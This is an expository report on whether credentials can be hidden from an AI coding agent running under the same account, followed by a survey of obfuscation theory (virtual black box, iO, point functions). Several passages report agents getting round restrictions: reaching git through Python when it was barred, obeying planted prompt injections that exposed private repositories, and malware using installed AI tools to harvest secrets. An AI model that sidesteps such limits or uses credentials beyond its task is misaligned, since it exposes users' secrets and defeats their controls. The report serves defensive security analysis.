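# Whether secrets can be hidden from an AI agent running in the same environment

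## What does it mean to hide a secret from a program on the same machine?

Hiding a secret from a program means keeping a value such as a password or key out of the program's reach while it runs on the same computer or a connected one. Operating systems have faced this problem since people first shared computers, and AI agents have given it a new form. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Those tools let it run commands and code. An agent that writes software has to read files, run tests and contact online services. The services require proof of identity, which therefore tends to be stored on the machine where the agent works. Developers often encrypt or disguise it, but whether that hides it from the agent depends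 on how computers keep programs separate.

### Credentials, accounts and encryption

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service who is asking. Many credentials are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for these tokens, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without also having to prove that they hold a cryptographic key.

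A typical case is the token that programmers use with GitHub, a service that stores software projects ("repositories"). According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a person on the command line must enter a username with the token, but GitHub doesn't use the username to authenticate them. The token gives the same access its owner has, except where its permissions restrict it. An older "classic" token can access every repository its owner can, while a newer "fine-grained" token can be limited to a few named repositories.

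The operating system runs each program as a process, with its own memory and a label for the user account it belongs to. When a process asks to open a file, the system normally checks the account, not the program's purpose, so a text editor, a backup tool and an AI agent started by the same person can normally open the same files. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses "domain" for the set of things a user's programs can directly access. This report uses a related term, "trust domain", for the programs, files and memory that a given program can read or change. Write access matters as much as read access, because a program that can rewrite another program can make it read data on its behalf.

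Browser makers faced this problem long before agents existed. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, from the project behind Chrome, puts software that runs under the user's own account outside the browser's threat model. Such software can replace programs, change settings and read any data the account owns, and Chromium holds that no application can defend itself against that. The same applies to a coding agent on a personal laptop. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) points out that such an agent has the user's access to secrets and logins and could use them.

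A developer can shrink the trust domain with a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent's code runs and can access only selected files and connections. This protects a credential only if the credential stays outside the sandbox. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that runs in a container, a common kind of sandbox, with its credentials inside. Every command the agent runs there inherits those credentials, and instructions planted in a project's documentation can lead the agent to send them to a stranger, even if the software has no flaws.

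In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 "skills", add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents, and found that 520 (3.1 percent) exposed credentials. In tests with mock credentials, 466 of the 520 were exploitable, and 92.5 percent of those cases arose in routine runs, with no special privileges.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can unscramble it. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder describe its purpose as making data safe "for transmission or storage in a physically unprotected environment", such as a tapped telephone line or a laptop left on a train. Chromium likewise recommends encrypting the whole disk to protect data on a lost or stolen computer. Once the owner logs in, the system unscrambles the disk for every program she runs, so disk encryption doesn't hide her files from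 her agent.

### The token file, the script and the missing place for the key

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent under her own account. Her project folder holds a file with an encrypted token for a code-hosting service. The folder also holds a short script that decrypts the token and calls the service, for instance to submit a set of changes for review. She wants the agent to submit changes without having the token.

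The encrypted file alone is useless to the agent. But the script has to work when she is away from the keyboard, so it needs access to the decryption key. The agent can read the key whether she puts it in the script or in another file. She can encrypt that other file, but then she has to store a key for it where the script can find it. However many layers of encryption she adds, the last key has to be stored unencrypted where the script can read it, and the agent can read anything the script can read under her account.

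The developers of Pidgin, a chat program, faced this regress when deciding how to store users' chat passwords. Pidgin's *Plain Text Passwords* lists four options: protect the passwords with a passphrase that the user types at each start, obscure them in a way that the program reverses automatically, store them in plain text in a file that only the owner's account can open, or don't store them. Pidgin stores no passwords by default and uses plain text for users who insist on storing them. The developers prefer a sensitive file to look sensitive, and they rejected obscuring the passwords because people will share a file they believe is encrypted.

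Storing a hash of the password does not help either if a chat server lets clients log in with the hash, because a thief who copies it can log in too. A hash is a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover a strong password, so the original password stays safe and the victim's other accounts are protected.

The regress does stop if the last key is kept somewhere else. With a typed passphrase, a person remembers it. That suits a chat program better than an agent meant to work through the night, and if the developer types the passphrase once in the morning, a process under her account holds the key or the token for the rest of the day. Cloud platforms have another way to end the regress. Miessler, writing about secret management on Amazon's cloud, explains that the platform signs a document attesting to a machine's identity, and the machine presents the document to the service that hands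 out secrets. This gives a new machine its first secret, but it doesn't by itself hide the secret from a program on that machine, since the document identifies the machine and an agent running there may be able to request the secret too.

For some developers, the regress never arises because they use no key. Chen and colleagues reproduce a skill whose author wrote a service's secret into the source code in Base64, a standard way of representing data as text characters. The encoded secret looks scrambled, but anyone can decode it without a key.

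### An attacker who sees everything

Textbook cryptography assumes that two parties have safe machines and that an attacker between them can see their messages and, in stronger versions, choose some of them. Wyseur (2009) describes this black-box attacker as someone who knows the algorithm and can examine its inputs and outputs but has no access to its internal execution. A white-box attacker has unrestricted access to the software while it runs. In *White-Box Cryptography*, Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues (2019) say this attacker can study the program's code, inspect and alter its memory, and change the intermediate results of a calculation. They also describe a grey-box attacker, between these two, who sees inputs and outputs plus some leakage, such as timing or power consumption.

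The white-box model dates from 2002 and fits cases where the attacker may own the device, as with films that a customer may play but not copy, or payment credentials on a phone. The agent in the developer's project folder is in nearly the same position. It can read the script and the token file, run the script any number of times, and run an altered copy to see what happens inside. However strong the cipher is, the script must at some point hold the token in readable form, because a service that uses bearer tokens accepts only the token itself.

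An ordinary account doesn't let an agent read the operating system's memory or other accounts' files, and some systems restrict processes from reading each other's memory even within one account. The all-seeing attacker therefore doesn't quite describe every agent. But I see no practical difference for the script, which the agent can open and rewrite. The remaining hope inside the trust domain is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. A mathematical proof shows that no method can do this perfectly for every program.

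"Attacker" is also a cryptographer's term, and the agent may intend no attack. Three sorts of behaviour come under it:

- An agent may simply take the shortest route to its goal. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that, when barred from running the version-control program git, reached the same functions through a Python script.
- An agent may obey text that someone planted where it would read it, which is known as prompt injection. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, class the person who plants it as an external adversary, who never touches the agent directly.
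- An agent may act against its instructions with no outsider involved. Vyskočil and colleagues list this as the "evil agent risk".

An agent can reach the same things in all three cases, but the cases differ in how hard it will look and where the secret will go afterwards. An agent trying to finish a task quickly may use a token it finds and do nothing else with it, while an injected instruction usually includes an address to send the token to.

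### Extraction and use

Extraction means obtaining a copy of the secret, and use means getting something done with it. Either can happen without the other. The developer's script is meant to allow use but prevent extraction.

An attacker can do a lot of harm by using a secret without extracting it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which someone posted a malicious message in a public repository. An agent read the message, then read its user's private repositories and made their contents public. The attacker didn't need the token's text, because the agent could already use the token, which covered everything the user could reach.

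Disguising a secret also doesn't prevent an attacker from using it if they can copy whatever contains it. An attacker who cannot extract the key from a program can copy the entire program and run it elsewhere, which Alpirez Bock and colleagues call code lifting. Pidgin's developers recognized a simpler case, in which someone copies another person's settings file into the same chat program and logs in without decoding anything.

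A stolen bearer token works from any machine until it expires or its owner cancels it, even long after the agent has stopped. Ganesan's other cases include malicious versions of Nx, a software package, which harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025, partly by using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. To prevent extraction, Ganesan proposes keys that never leave secure hardware. The design, which has not been built, would stop ordinary software from extracting the keys, but hostile code on the same machine could still request signatures from the hardware. Ganesan adds a check on which process is making the request, but concedes that most desktop systems cannot reliably verify this.

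### Constraining an agent and raising its effort

A protection constrains an agent if the agent can't feasibly recover the secret with everything in its reach. It raises effort if recovery is feasible but takes time or money. The distinction goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder, who discussed the "work factor", which compares the resources needed to get round a mechanism with those the attacker has. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. That might be enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them in less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that systematic attack may be logically impossible against other mechanisms, so an attacker can only wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in the implementation.

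The same cipher can stop an agent or barely slow it down, depending on where the key is kept. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine trying a trillion per second would need some 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If the developer keeps the key only in her head and never types it on the laptop, the agent has no practical way to read the encrypted file. If the key is stored in the next file, the agent only has to open two files instead of one.

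Disguising a stored token so that the agent must open two files to read it may still be useful. Pidgin's developers thought a disguise worse than nothing because it misleads the owner, but their argument is about people who pass files around, and it carries less weight with an owner who knows the disguise's limits. Agents can come across credentials without looking for them, because agent software feeds printed output straight into the model's working text. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 1,007 of 1,371 vulnerabilities came from scripts that printed credentials while running. A disguise may prevent some of these accidents, but not when the script prints the decrypted token. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed that features built to prevent mistakes can give just enough control that any breach is probably deliberate, which is useful to whoever reads the logs afterwards, but they thought it wrong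 to call such features security.

### Three places for a secret

A secret can be in one of three places relative to the agent. It can be inside the agent's trust domain, as the developer's token and key are. It can be on the same machine but behind a boundary that someone other than the agent enforces: a separate user account, a sandbox that separates the agent from the secret, or a security chip. Or it can be on another machine, which the agent can contact only by sending requests.

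The middle case is easier to claim than to achieve, because a check is a boundary only if the agent cannot alter or bypass it. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular general-purpose agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. If input text subverts such an agent, the agent already has the same privileges as the check that is supposed to restrict it. Saltzer and Schroeder's remedy was the "protected subsystem", a set of programs and data in their own domain, which other programs can call only at fixed entry points.

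Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, an open-source environment for coding agents. The agent runs in a container, and the credentials stay in a vault outside it. A separate service called a credential broker holds them and adds them to the agent's outgoing requests. The designers trust the host machine, its operating system and the container's isolation, and they treat escapes from the container as out of scope.

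One credential in their design is the key that an agent needs to pay for its use of a commercial model. A hijacked agent could leak this key like any other credential, so the key must be hidden from the agent even though the agent depends on it. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that the key cannot be kept anywhere the agent can operate freely.

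## What do the proofs about obfuscated programs rule out?

According to the blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014), most practical obfuscation consists of roadblocks that slow a reverse engineer down until she gives up. Cryptographers wanted to know whether obfuscation could do more than raise the effort required, and constrain an attacker as a good cipher does when the key is kept elsewhere. To find out, they needed a definition of obfuscation exact enough to prove whether it could be met.

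### The virtual black box

The standard definition comes from Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper they first presented in 2001. An obfuscator is a procedure O that turns a program P into a new program O(P). A virtual black-box obfuscator has to meet three conditions:

- **Same function.** O(P) gives the same output as P on every input.
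- **Limited slowdown.** O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P. If P has size n, O(P) may have size n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ.
- **Virtual black box.** Whatever an attacker can efficiently work out from the code of O(P), a "simulator" can work out about as well by running P on inputs of its choice and looking at the outputs.

The simulator is an algorithm that never receives any code. Formally, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every program P,

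|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ(|P|) = 1]| ≤ α(|P|).

Here |P| is the size of P, and Sᴾ means that S can query P but not read its code. The function α is "negligible", which means that as |P| grows, α shrinks faster than 1/|P|ᵏ for every fixed k. A and S each output a single bit, such as a guess at whether the first bit of a key is 1.

The slowdown condition rules out a trivial solution. Without it, an obfuscator could replace any program with fixed-length inputs with a table of its outputs. The table would reveal nothing that couldn't be learned by querying the program, but for 128-bit inputs it would have 2¹²⁸ rows.

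Restricting the attacker's output to a single bit makes the definition easier to satisfy. If the attacker could output anything, it could output O(P) itself, and a simulator can't write a working copy of a program from a limited number of queries unless the program is very simple. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest version of the condition because they wanted to prove that even that version can't be satisfied.

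Even a perfect black box would not hide the developer's bearer token, because her script includes the token in its output. The definition is useful for keys that affect the output without appearing in it, such as signing or decryption keys. Even then, it only covers extracting the key. An agent can still use a perfectly obfuscated signing program to sign any message the program accepts.

### The proof with 3-bit secrets

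Barak and colleagues prove their result by constructing programs that no obfuscator can protect. The simplest version of the argument uses two programs and two random secrets, *a* and *b*. Suppose *a* is 101 and *b* is 011.

One program, the lockbox, returns 011 on input 101 and 000 on any other input. The other, the tester, takes a program as input, runs it on 101, and returns 1 if the result is 011 and 0 otherwise. The proof also uses a decoy, an empty lockbox that returns 000 on every input. The attacker gets a tester and a lockbox, both obfuscated, and has to work out whether the lockbox is real or empty.

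An attacker who has the code feeds the lockbox to the tester:

1. The obfuscated tester behaves like the original, so it runs the file it receives on 101.
2. The obfuscated lockbox also behaves like the original, so it returns 011.
3. The tester compares this with *b* and returns 1.

With an empty lockbox, step 2 gives 000 and the tester returns 0. The attacker gets its answer after one run without reading any of the scrambled code, so the attack succeeds no matter how well the obfuscator scrambled the programs, as long as they still work.

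A simulator can send inputs to the lockbox and programs to the tester, but it doesn't have the lockbox's code to give the tester. It can guess *a*, with a 1 in 8 chance of being right. It can also submit a program of its own. A program that returns 011 for every input would pass, but the simulator doesn't know *b*, so it again has a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the right constant.

With 3-bit secrets, the simulator can try all eight inputs, so this small example doesn't violate the definition. The problem arises with longer secrets. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Block, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, works out the odds for a version in which a single program does both jobs. If the secrets have λ bits, a simulator that makes q queries gets a useful reply with probability at most 2q/2^λ. The factor of 2 appears because a query can succeed either by being *a* or by being a program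 that maps *a* to *b*.

For one query and 3-bit secrets, the bound is 2/8, or 25 percent. A simulator that made a trillion queries a second for a year would make about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ queries. With 128-bit secrets, its chance of getting even one useful reply would be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The attacker with the code still needs only one run. No efficient simulator can match the attacker, so the third condition fails.

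Barak and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between having a program and only being able to query it. A program is "a succinct description of the function", and someone who has it can give that description to other programs as input.

### From two programs to one

The definition concerns a single obfuscated program, so Barak and colleagues merge the lockbox and the tester into one. The merged program takes an extra input bit, which selects the lockbox if it is 0 and the tester if it is 1. An attacker makes two copies of the obfuscated program, fixes this bit at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and feeds the first copy to the second as input. The merger doesn't help a simulator, because querying the merged program is equivalent to querying the two separately.

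Block gives a more compact construction with a third secret, *c*. The program returns *b* when its input is *a*, and *c* when its input is a program that maps *a* to *b*. The obfuscated program itself maps *a* to *b*, so anyone who runs it on its own code gets *c*, which could be any value the programmer wanted to hide.

A tester may also be given programs that never finish, so Barak and colleagues have it stop running a program after a fixed number of steps. The slowdown condition guarantees that an obfuscated lockbox finishes within that limit, so an obfuscator can't prevent the attack by making the lockbox extremely slow.

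Circuits need more work. Cryptographers often model a program as a circuit, a network of logic gates with a fixed number of input wires. A circuit of this kind is larger than its own input, so nobody can feed it to itself. Barak and colleagues get round this by letting the attacker pass the lockbox to the tester one gate at a time. Their new tester has a key of its own and performs three operations:

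- It gives out the bits of *a* in encrypted form.
- It takes two encrypted bits and a logical operation such as AND, and returns the result, also encrypted.
- It takes a string of encrypted bits and returns *a* if they decrypt to *b*.

In the 3-bit example, an attacker with the code asks for the encrypted bits of 101. It then follows the obfuscated lockbox's wiring, sending the tester the two encrypted bits that enter each gate and receiving the encrypted bit that leaves. After the last gate it has an encrypted 011, which it can't read. It submits these bits and the tester returns 101. It then runs the lockbox on 101 and gets 011, so the lockbox is real. A simulator can obtain the same encrypted copy of *a*, but it can't see the lockbox's gates or how they are wired. Block's circuit proof uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone calculate on encrypted data without the key, so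 the attacker can work through the gates without the tester's help.

The results for ordinary programs (formally, Turing machines) rest on no unproved assumption. The circuit version uses encryption, so it needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that these exist, but secure ciphers and signatures require them. For circuit obfuscators that run efficiently, Barak and colleagues remove even this assumption. If such an obfuscator existed, obfuscating a lockbox with a random bit inside would itself be a one-way function, because reversing it would reveal the hidden bit. The proof can then use this function to derive a contradiction, so no efficient circuit obfuscator exists.

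Relaxing the requirements on obfuscators helps little. If one-way functions exist, Barak and colleagues can build circuits whose entire original source code anyone can efficiently reconstruct from any equivalent circuit. Someone who can only query such a circuit can't even distinguish a certain part of its code from random bits. The result holds for obfuscators that have unlimited computing time, only have to hide one particular bit, or produce programs that occasionally make mistakes. If factoring large numbers is hard, it also holds for very shallow circuits.

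### Signature and encryption schemes that leak their keys

The lockbox with a built-in tester is a contrived example, so Barak and colleagues also studied programs that people do want to obfuscate, namely those that sign, encrypt or authenticate messages with a secret key. They showed that if secure schemes of these kinds exist, some of them have a key that can be extracted from any program that implements the scheme.

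Their signature scheme is the easiest to follow. It starts from any secure scheme with a signing key K. The designer adds a circuit U from the unobfuscatable family described above. U comes with a hidden value *u*, which anyone can compute from code that implements U, but which looks random to someone who can only query U. A signature on a message in the new scheme has three parts:

- the ordinary signature on the message,
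- the output of U on the message,
- K XOR *u*, which has a 1 wherever the bits of K and *u* differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

Suppose K is 110 and *u* is 011. Every signature then contains 101. Someone who sees only signatures learns nothing about K from this, because each of the eight possible keys would give 101 with a suitable *u*. But someone who has a program that produces these signatures can separate out a working copy of U, recover *u* = 011, and compute 101 XOR 011 = 110. The scheme therefore meets the standard definition of security as long as the owner keeps the signing program to herself, but anyone she gives it to can recover her key, however the program is obfuscated.

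Barak and colleagues constructed similar examples for encryption, message authentication codes (short tags that let two parties who share a key check that a message is genuine) and pseudorandom functions (keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key). In 2001 they proved the encryption result only under a relaxed notion of security, in which nobody encrypts the same message twice. The full version of their paper covers encryption that uses fresh randomness each time, as the usual notion of security requires.

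Before any public-key encryption system was known, Diffie and Hellman, who invented the idea, suggested building one by putting an ordinary encryption program through a "one-way compiler" and publishing the result. Everyone could then encrypt, but only the owner of the key could decrypt. Barak and colleagues proved that no compiler can do this for every secure encryption scheme.

For some schemes, though, publishing the encryption program is harmless. In any public-key system, the owner makes that program public, and it doesn't help anyone decrypt. Barak and colleagues make this point themselves. It matters for credentials because whether a program leaks its key can depend on the scheme.

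The signature example shows that obfuscating a secure signature scheme can make it insecure, even with a good obfuscator. A developer who wants to give an agent an obfuscated signing program therefore needs an argument that the particular scheme stays secure when obfuscated. I would not read much into the example as a warning about real software, because no sane designer attaches a masked copy of the signing key to every signature.

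### Attackers with side information

These examples were so artificial that it might still have been possible to obfuscate most useful programs. Goldwasser and Kalai argued in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005) that this was unlikely if the attacker knows something besides the obfuscated program.

In one of their examples, Alice wants her assistant Bob to read her encrypted mail about travel. She gives him an obfuscated program that decrypts a message and shows it only if the subject is travel. A month later she gives him another for mail about recruiting. Both programs contain her decryption key, so when Bob studies either of them he has the other as side information. In another example, Alice and Carol have separate signing keys and both delegate some signing to Bob. When he attacks one person's program, he still has the other's as side information, although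 it is independent of the program he is attacking.

An agent on a developer's machine will usually be in Bob's position. It may find old versions of a program, logs of its output, or other tools that use the same key.

Goldwasser and Kalai therefore strengthen the definition. The attacker and the simulator both receive the same extra information, and the simulator must still do as well as the attacker. In the "dependent" case, the information may be related to the program. In the "independent" case, the information is fixed before the program is picked at random from a known family.

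For independent side information, there is a proof, which relies on no unproved assumption, that no obfuscator works for certain "filter" programs. A filter program computes a value only for callers who supply a valid solution to a puzzle. To illustrate the general idea, a program might certify a user's identity only if the user supplies a secret number that matches it. The theorem applies when the puzzles come from an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest kinds whose solutions are easy to check) and the protected computation is, for instance, encryption or randomized signing.

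The result for dependent side information is broader but conditional. It concerns families of programs with high "pseudo-entropy", which roughly means that on some list of inputs, the outputs look to any efficient observer as if they contained more randomness than a program of the permitted size could store. All pseudorandom functions have this property, as do secure encryption schemes and randomized signature schemes, provided they generate their randomness with a secret pseudorandom function.

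The proof again relies on the fact that a program is a short description. Suppose a locked message opens only for someone who supplies a short program that reproduces the outputs on the list. The obfuscated program is such a program, so its holder can open the message. A simulator can query every input on the list, but it can't compress the answers into a short program. Suppose the obfuscated program is 10,000 bits long and the outputs on the list have 10,128 bits of randomness. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, and each has at most a 2⁻¹⁰¹²⁸ chance of matching random outputs, so the chance that any of them matches is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The real outputs only look random, but a simulator that could find a short program for them could also tell them from random ones.

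In 2005 there was no agreed way to build the locked message, so Goldwasser and Kalai could prove only that one of two limits must hold. When the attacker has side information that depends on the obfuscated program, either such locked messages cannot be securely obfuscated, or no family of programs with high pseudo-entropy can be.

Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) largely closed this gap in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*. They build the locked message with witness encryption, in which the solution to a puzzle serves as the decryption key. If witness encryption exists, no family with high pseudo-entropy has a virtual black-box obfuscator that withstands dependent side information. Assuming indistinguishability obfuscation exists, they extend the result to independent side information. This weaker kind of obfuscation requires only that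 nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equal-sized programs with the same behaviour. Achieving it would therefore rule out virtual black-box obfuscation for most cryptographic programs.

Bitansky and colleagues also show that side information is harder to exclude than it seems. The original definition allows a different simulator for each attacker and doesn't require any way of finding it. They prove that requiring one universal simulator that works from the attacker's code is equivalent to requiring security with side information, essentially because the code can contain that information.

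In the proofs with dependent side information, the leak is a bit that somebody had already locked in the message. That bit could be part of a signing key, but only if somebody who knew the key put it there. In the proofs with independent side information, the leak is a scrambled summary of the program's outputs. Either leak is enough to break the definition, but neither gives an agent a way to get a signing key out of an ordinary folder of logs and old scripts.

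### Is obfuscation impossible?

Many people took the 2001 paper to mean that obfuscating programs is impossible. According to a news article in Communications of the ACM, the paper seemed to dash researchers' hopes. Barak writes in an essay about the meaning of the results that they caused "some confusion".

The theorem shows that every obfuscator fails to protect at least one program. It is commonly misread as showing that no obfuscator can protect any program. The halting problem is easy to misread in the same way. No method can determine for every program whether it will stop, but a program that prints one line and exits clearly will. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) describes the obfuscation result more carefully, saying that virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible "in general".

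Some programs do have virtual black-box obfuscators. A program that anyone can reconstruct from a few queries is a trivial case, because it has nothing to hide. Password checkers, which accept one input and reject all others, are a more useful case, although their security proofs assume that certain problems are hard to solve. In 2014, Bitansky and colleagues called the classification of obfuscatable programs "still not well understood", and *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) describes the size of the class as an open question.

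Simplicity alone probably doesn't determine which programs can be obfuscated. The counterexample of Barak and colleagues is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, so any class of programs too simple to contain it would also exclude much of cryptography. Whether a program can be obfuscated has to depend on what it computes.

The 2001 theorem often doesn't settle whether a particular program can hide a particular key. It doesn't show, for example, that an obfuscated version of a standard cipher must leak its key. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) still treated the existence of secure white-box versions of the ciphers DES and AES as an open question, even after attackers had broken the published designs. The theorem's definition of obfuscation also describes what happens as programs and secrets grow, so it doesn't directly apply to one script with one 128-bit key.

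None of this should reassure a developer who plans to leave an obfuscated key where an agent can read it. The theorem rules out a tool that protects every program, so she needs a reason to trust the result for her own program. Testing gives her only weak evidence. Barak compares obfuscators that have no exact security definition to an addition routine that "usually" returns the right sum, and thinks the addition routine is safer to build on. Hours of ordinary use would probably expose the routine's errors, but an attacker of an obfuscated program will look for the inputs that no tester thought of.

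Barak concludes that any definition that replaces the virtual black box must be weak enough to avoid the counterexample but strong enough to be meaningful. The 2001 paper had already suggested two weaker definitions that its proof doesn't rule out, including indistinguishability obfuscation.

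## What can provably be hidden inside a program?

A program can check a password without containing it. When a user picks a password, the program stores only its hash, a one-way fingerprint. At each login, the program hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An agent that reads every line of this program finds the hash but can use it only to test guesses.

### Programs that recognize a value

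Cryptographers call the general form a point function. It returns 1 for a single input *p* and 0 for every other input. Goldwasser and Rothblum, in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, describe a simple way to obfuscate one. The obfuscator computes R(*p*), where R is a public function whose outputs look random, and writes a program that returns 1 on input *x* exactly when R(*x*) = R(*p*). The program contains no other information about *p*.

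The security proof treats R as a "random oracle", a truly random function that anyone can query. Real hash functions only approximate this. Other constructions avoid the oracle by assuming that a specific problem is hard. One requires a permutation that is easy to compute but exceptionally hard to reverse.

A small change lets the program release a message when it receives the right input. Suppose R(*p*) is 11001010. The program stores the first half, 1100, to check the input and uses the second half, 1010, to mask the message. If the message is 0111, the program stores 1010 XOR 0111 = 1101. Anyone who supplies *p* can recompute 1010 and unmask the message. Without *p*, a person has only 1100 and 1101. A real program would use much longer values.

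Lockable obfuscation goes further by hiding both a calculation and a value. The program runs the calculation on its input and releases the message only if the result equals the value. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) lists lockable obfuscation among the tools cryptographers have built from a well-studied problem about noisy equations.

All of these methods need an unlocking value that is hard to guess. Cryptographers measure this by min-entropy. A value has *k* bits of min-entropy if the most likely guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A random four-digit PIN has about 13.3 bits, so an agent can run the program on all 10,000 PINs. It can guess weak passphrases the same way. No obfuscator can prevent this, because the program has to accept the right value.

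The unlocking value also has to be kept off the machine. The developer from the running example could put her token in a program that releases it only when given *p*, a random 128-bit value. Neither the agent nor her script could get the token without *p*. If she stores *p* where the script can read it, the agent can read it too. If a colleague sends *p* on the day of a software release, the token stays hidden until then, but an agent that runs the program afterwards has both *p* and the token. The method therefore works better for a secret that nobody needs until some later event than for one that a script needs every hour.

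### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Point functions are a narrow class of programs. Indistinguishability obfuscation, usually shortened to iO, is a definition that an obfuscator might meet for every program. It keeps the first two conditions of virtual black-box obfuscation, that the program still works and doesn't become too large or slow. The third condition concerns pairs of programs. If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, then every efficient attacker A must satisfy

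|Pr[A(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ α(|C₀|),

where α is again negligible. In other words, nobody can tell which of the two programs the obfuscator started from.

Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, shows how demanding this is with an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One program searches for two such primes and returns "true" if it finds them. Another returns "true" for every even number above 2 without searching. If the conjecture is correct, the two programs behave identically on these numbers, so their obfuscated versions must look alike, provided the originals are the same size.

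iO escapes the lockbox proof because a real lockbox and an empty one give different outputs on one input, so the definition allows an attacker to tell them apart.

However, the definition doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed how to meet it for a simple kind of program, a decision diagram that reads its input once from left to right and branches on each bit. The obfuscator outputs the smallest equivalent diagram, which is unique and easy to compute, so two diagrams with the same behaviour have identical obfuscated versions.

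The smallest version of a diagram that checks for the 3-bit password 101 continues if the first bit is 1, continues if the second is 0, and accepts if the third is 1. Anyone can read the password off it, even though the obfuscator meets the definition perfectly.

### The best possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a definition with a clearer meaning, calling an obfuscator "best possible" if its output leaks no more than any other program of similar size with the same behaviour. Formally, for every efficient learner L there is an efficient simulator S such that, whenever C₁ and C₂ have the same size and behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell L(O(C₁)) from S(C₂). S can therefore learn whatever L learns from the obfuscated program by using any equivalent program, including one that an expert wrote specifically to hide that information.

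For efficient obfuscators, this definition and iO are equivalent. The proof that iO is best possible is short. The simulator receives C₂, obfuscates it, and runs L on the result. Since O(C₁) and O(C₂) are indistinguishable, L's outputs on them are too.

Best-possible obfuscation can't hide the password in the decision diagrams, because every equivalent diagram reveals it. Ordinary programs can hide a password better because they can use hashing. Suppose the developer writes a check that compares the input with a plain-text password, then pads it with useless instructions until it is as long as a hashed check. If no two inputs have the same hash, the two checks behave identically. An indistinguishability obfuscator would then hide the plain-text password as well as if she had started from the hashed check.

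Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a program containing its owner's bank password. The obfuscator hides the password as long as some program could do the same job without revealing the password. The owner doesn't need to have that program, but she needs a reason to believe it exists.

Barak points out that this is awkward, because to show that iO protects a key, one apparently has to find an equivalent program that doesn't leak the key, and anyone who had that program could use it instead. Cryptographers have mostly avoided the problem by designing new schemes around the obfuscator. In 2013, for example, Garg and colleagues used iO to build functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn a chosen function of an encrypted message and nothing else. Designing a new scheme doesn't help a developer whose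 code-hosting service has already decided what kind of credential it accepts.

iO also hides nothing useful unless some problems are hard. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, consider what would happen if P equalled NP, so that every problem with easily checked solutions was also easy to solve. Efficient iO would then exist. The obfuscator could list all circuits in a fixed order and output the first one with the same behaviour as its input. But password checks would be worthless, because finding an input that a program accepts is itself a problem with easily checked solutions.

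### Four assumptions

In 2001 nobody knew whether efficient iO was possible. Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate for general programs in 2013, and many others followed. Each relied on a new assumption introduced to prove it secure, and cryptanalysts broke several of these assumptions. According to Quanta Magazine, some researchers began to suspect that iO was impossible.

Jain and colleagues changed this in 2020. They proved that iO exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four older problems are hard, even for attackers whose running time grows almost exponentially:

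- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Someone picks secret numbers and publishes many equations about them, with a small error in each answer. Suppose the secrets are 3 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The equation 2·3 + 4·5 gives 26, which is 9 modulo 17, and the published answer might be 10. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell such answers from random numbers.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN), over large fields.** Most answers are exact, but a few have a completely random error. With 10,000 secret numbers and one of the permitted settings, about one answer in 100 has an error.
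- **Symmetric external Diffie–Hellman (SXDH).** This concerns two algebraic groups and a map that combines their elements. In each group, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ can't tell gˣʸ from a random element.
- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** The generator stretches *n* random bits into *n*^(1+τ) random-looking bits, for some constant τ above 0, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

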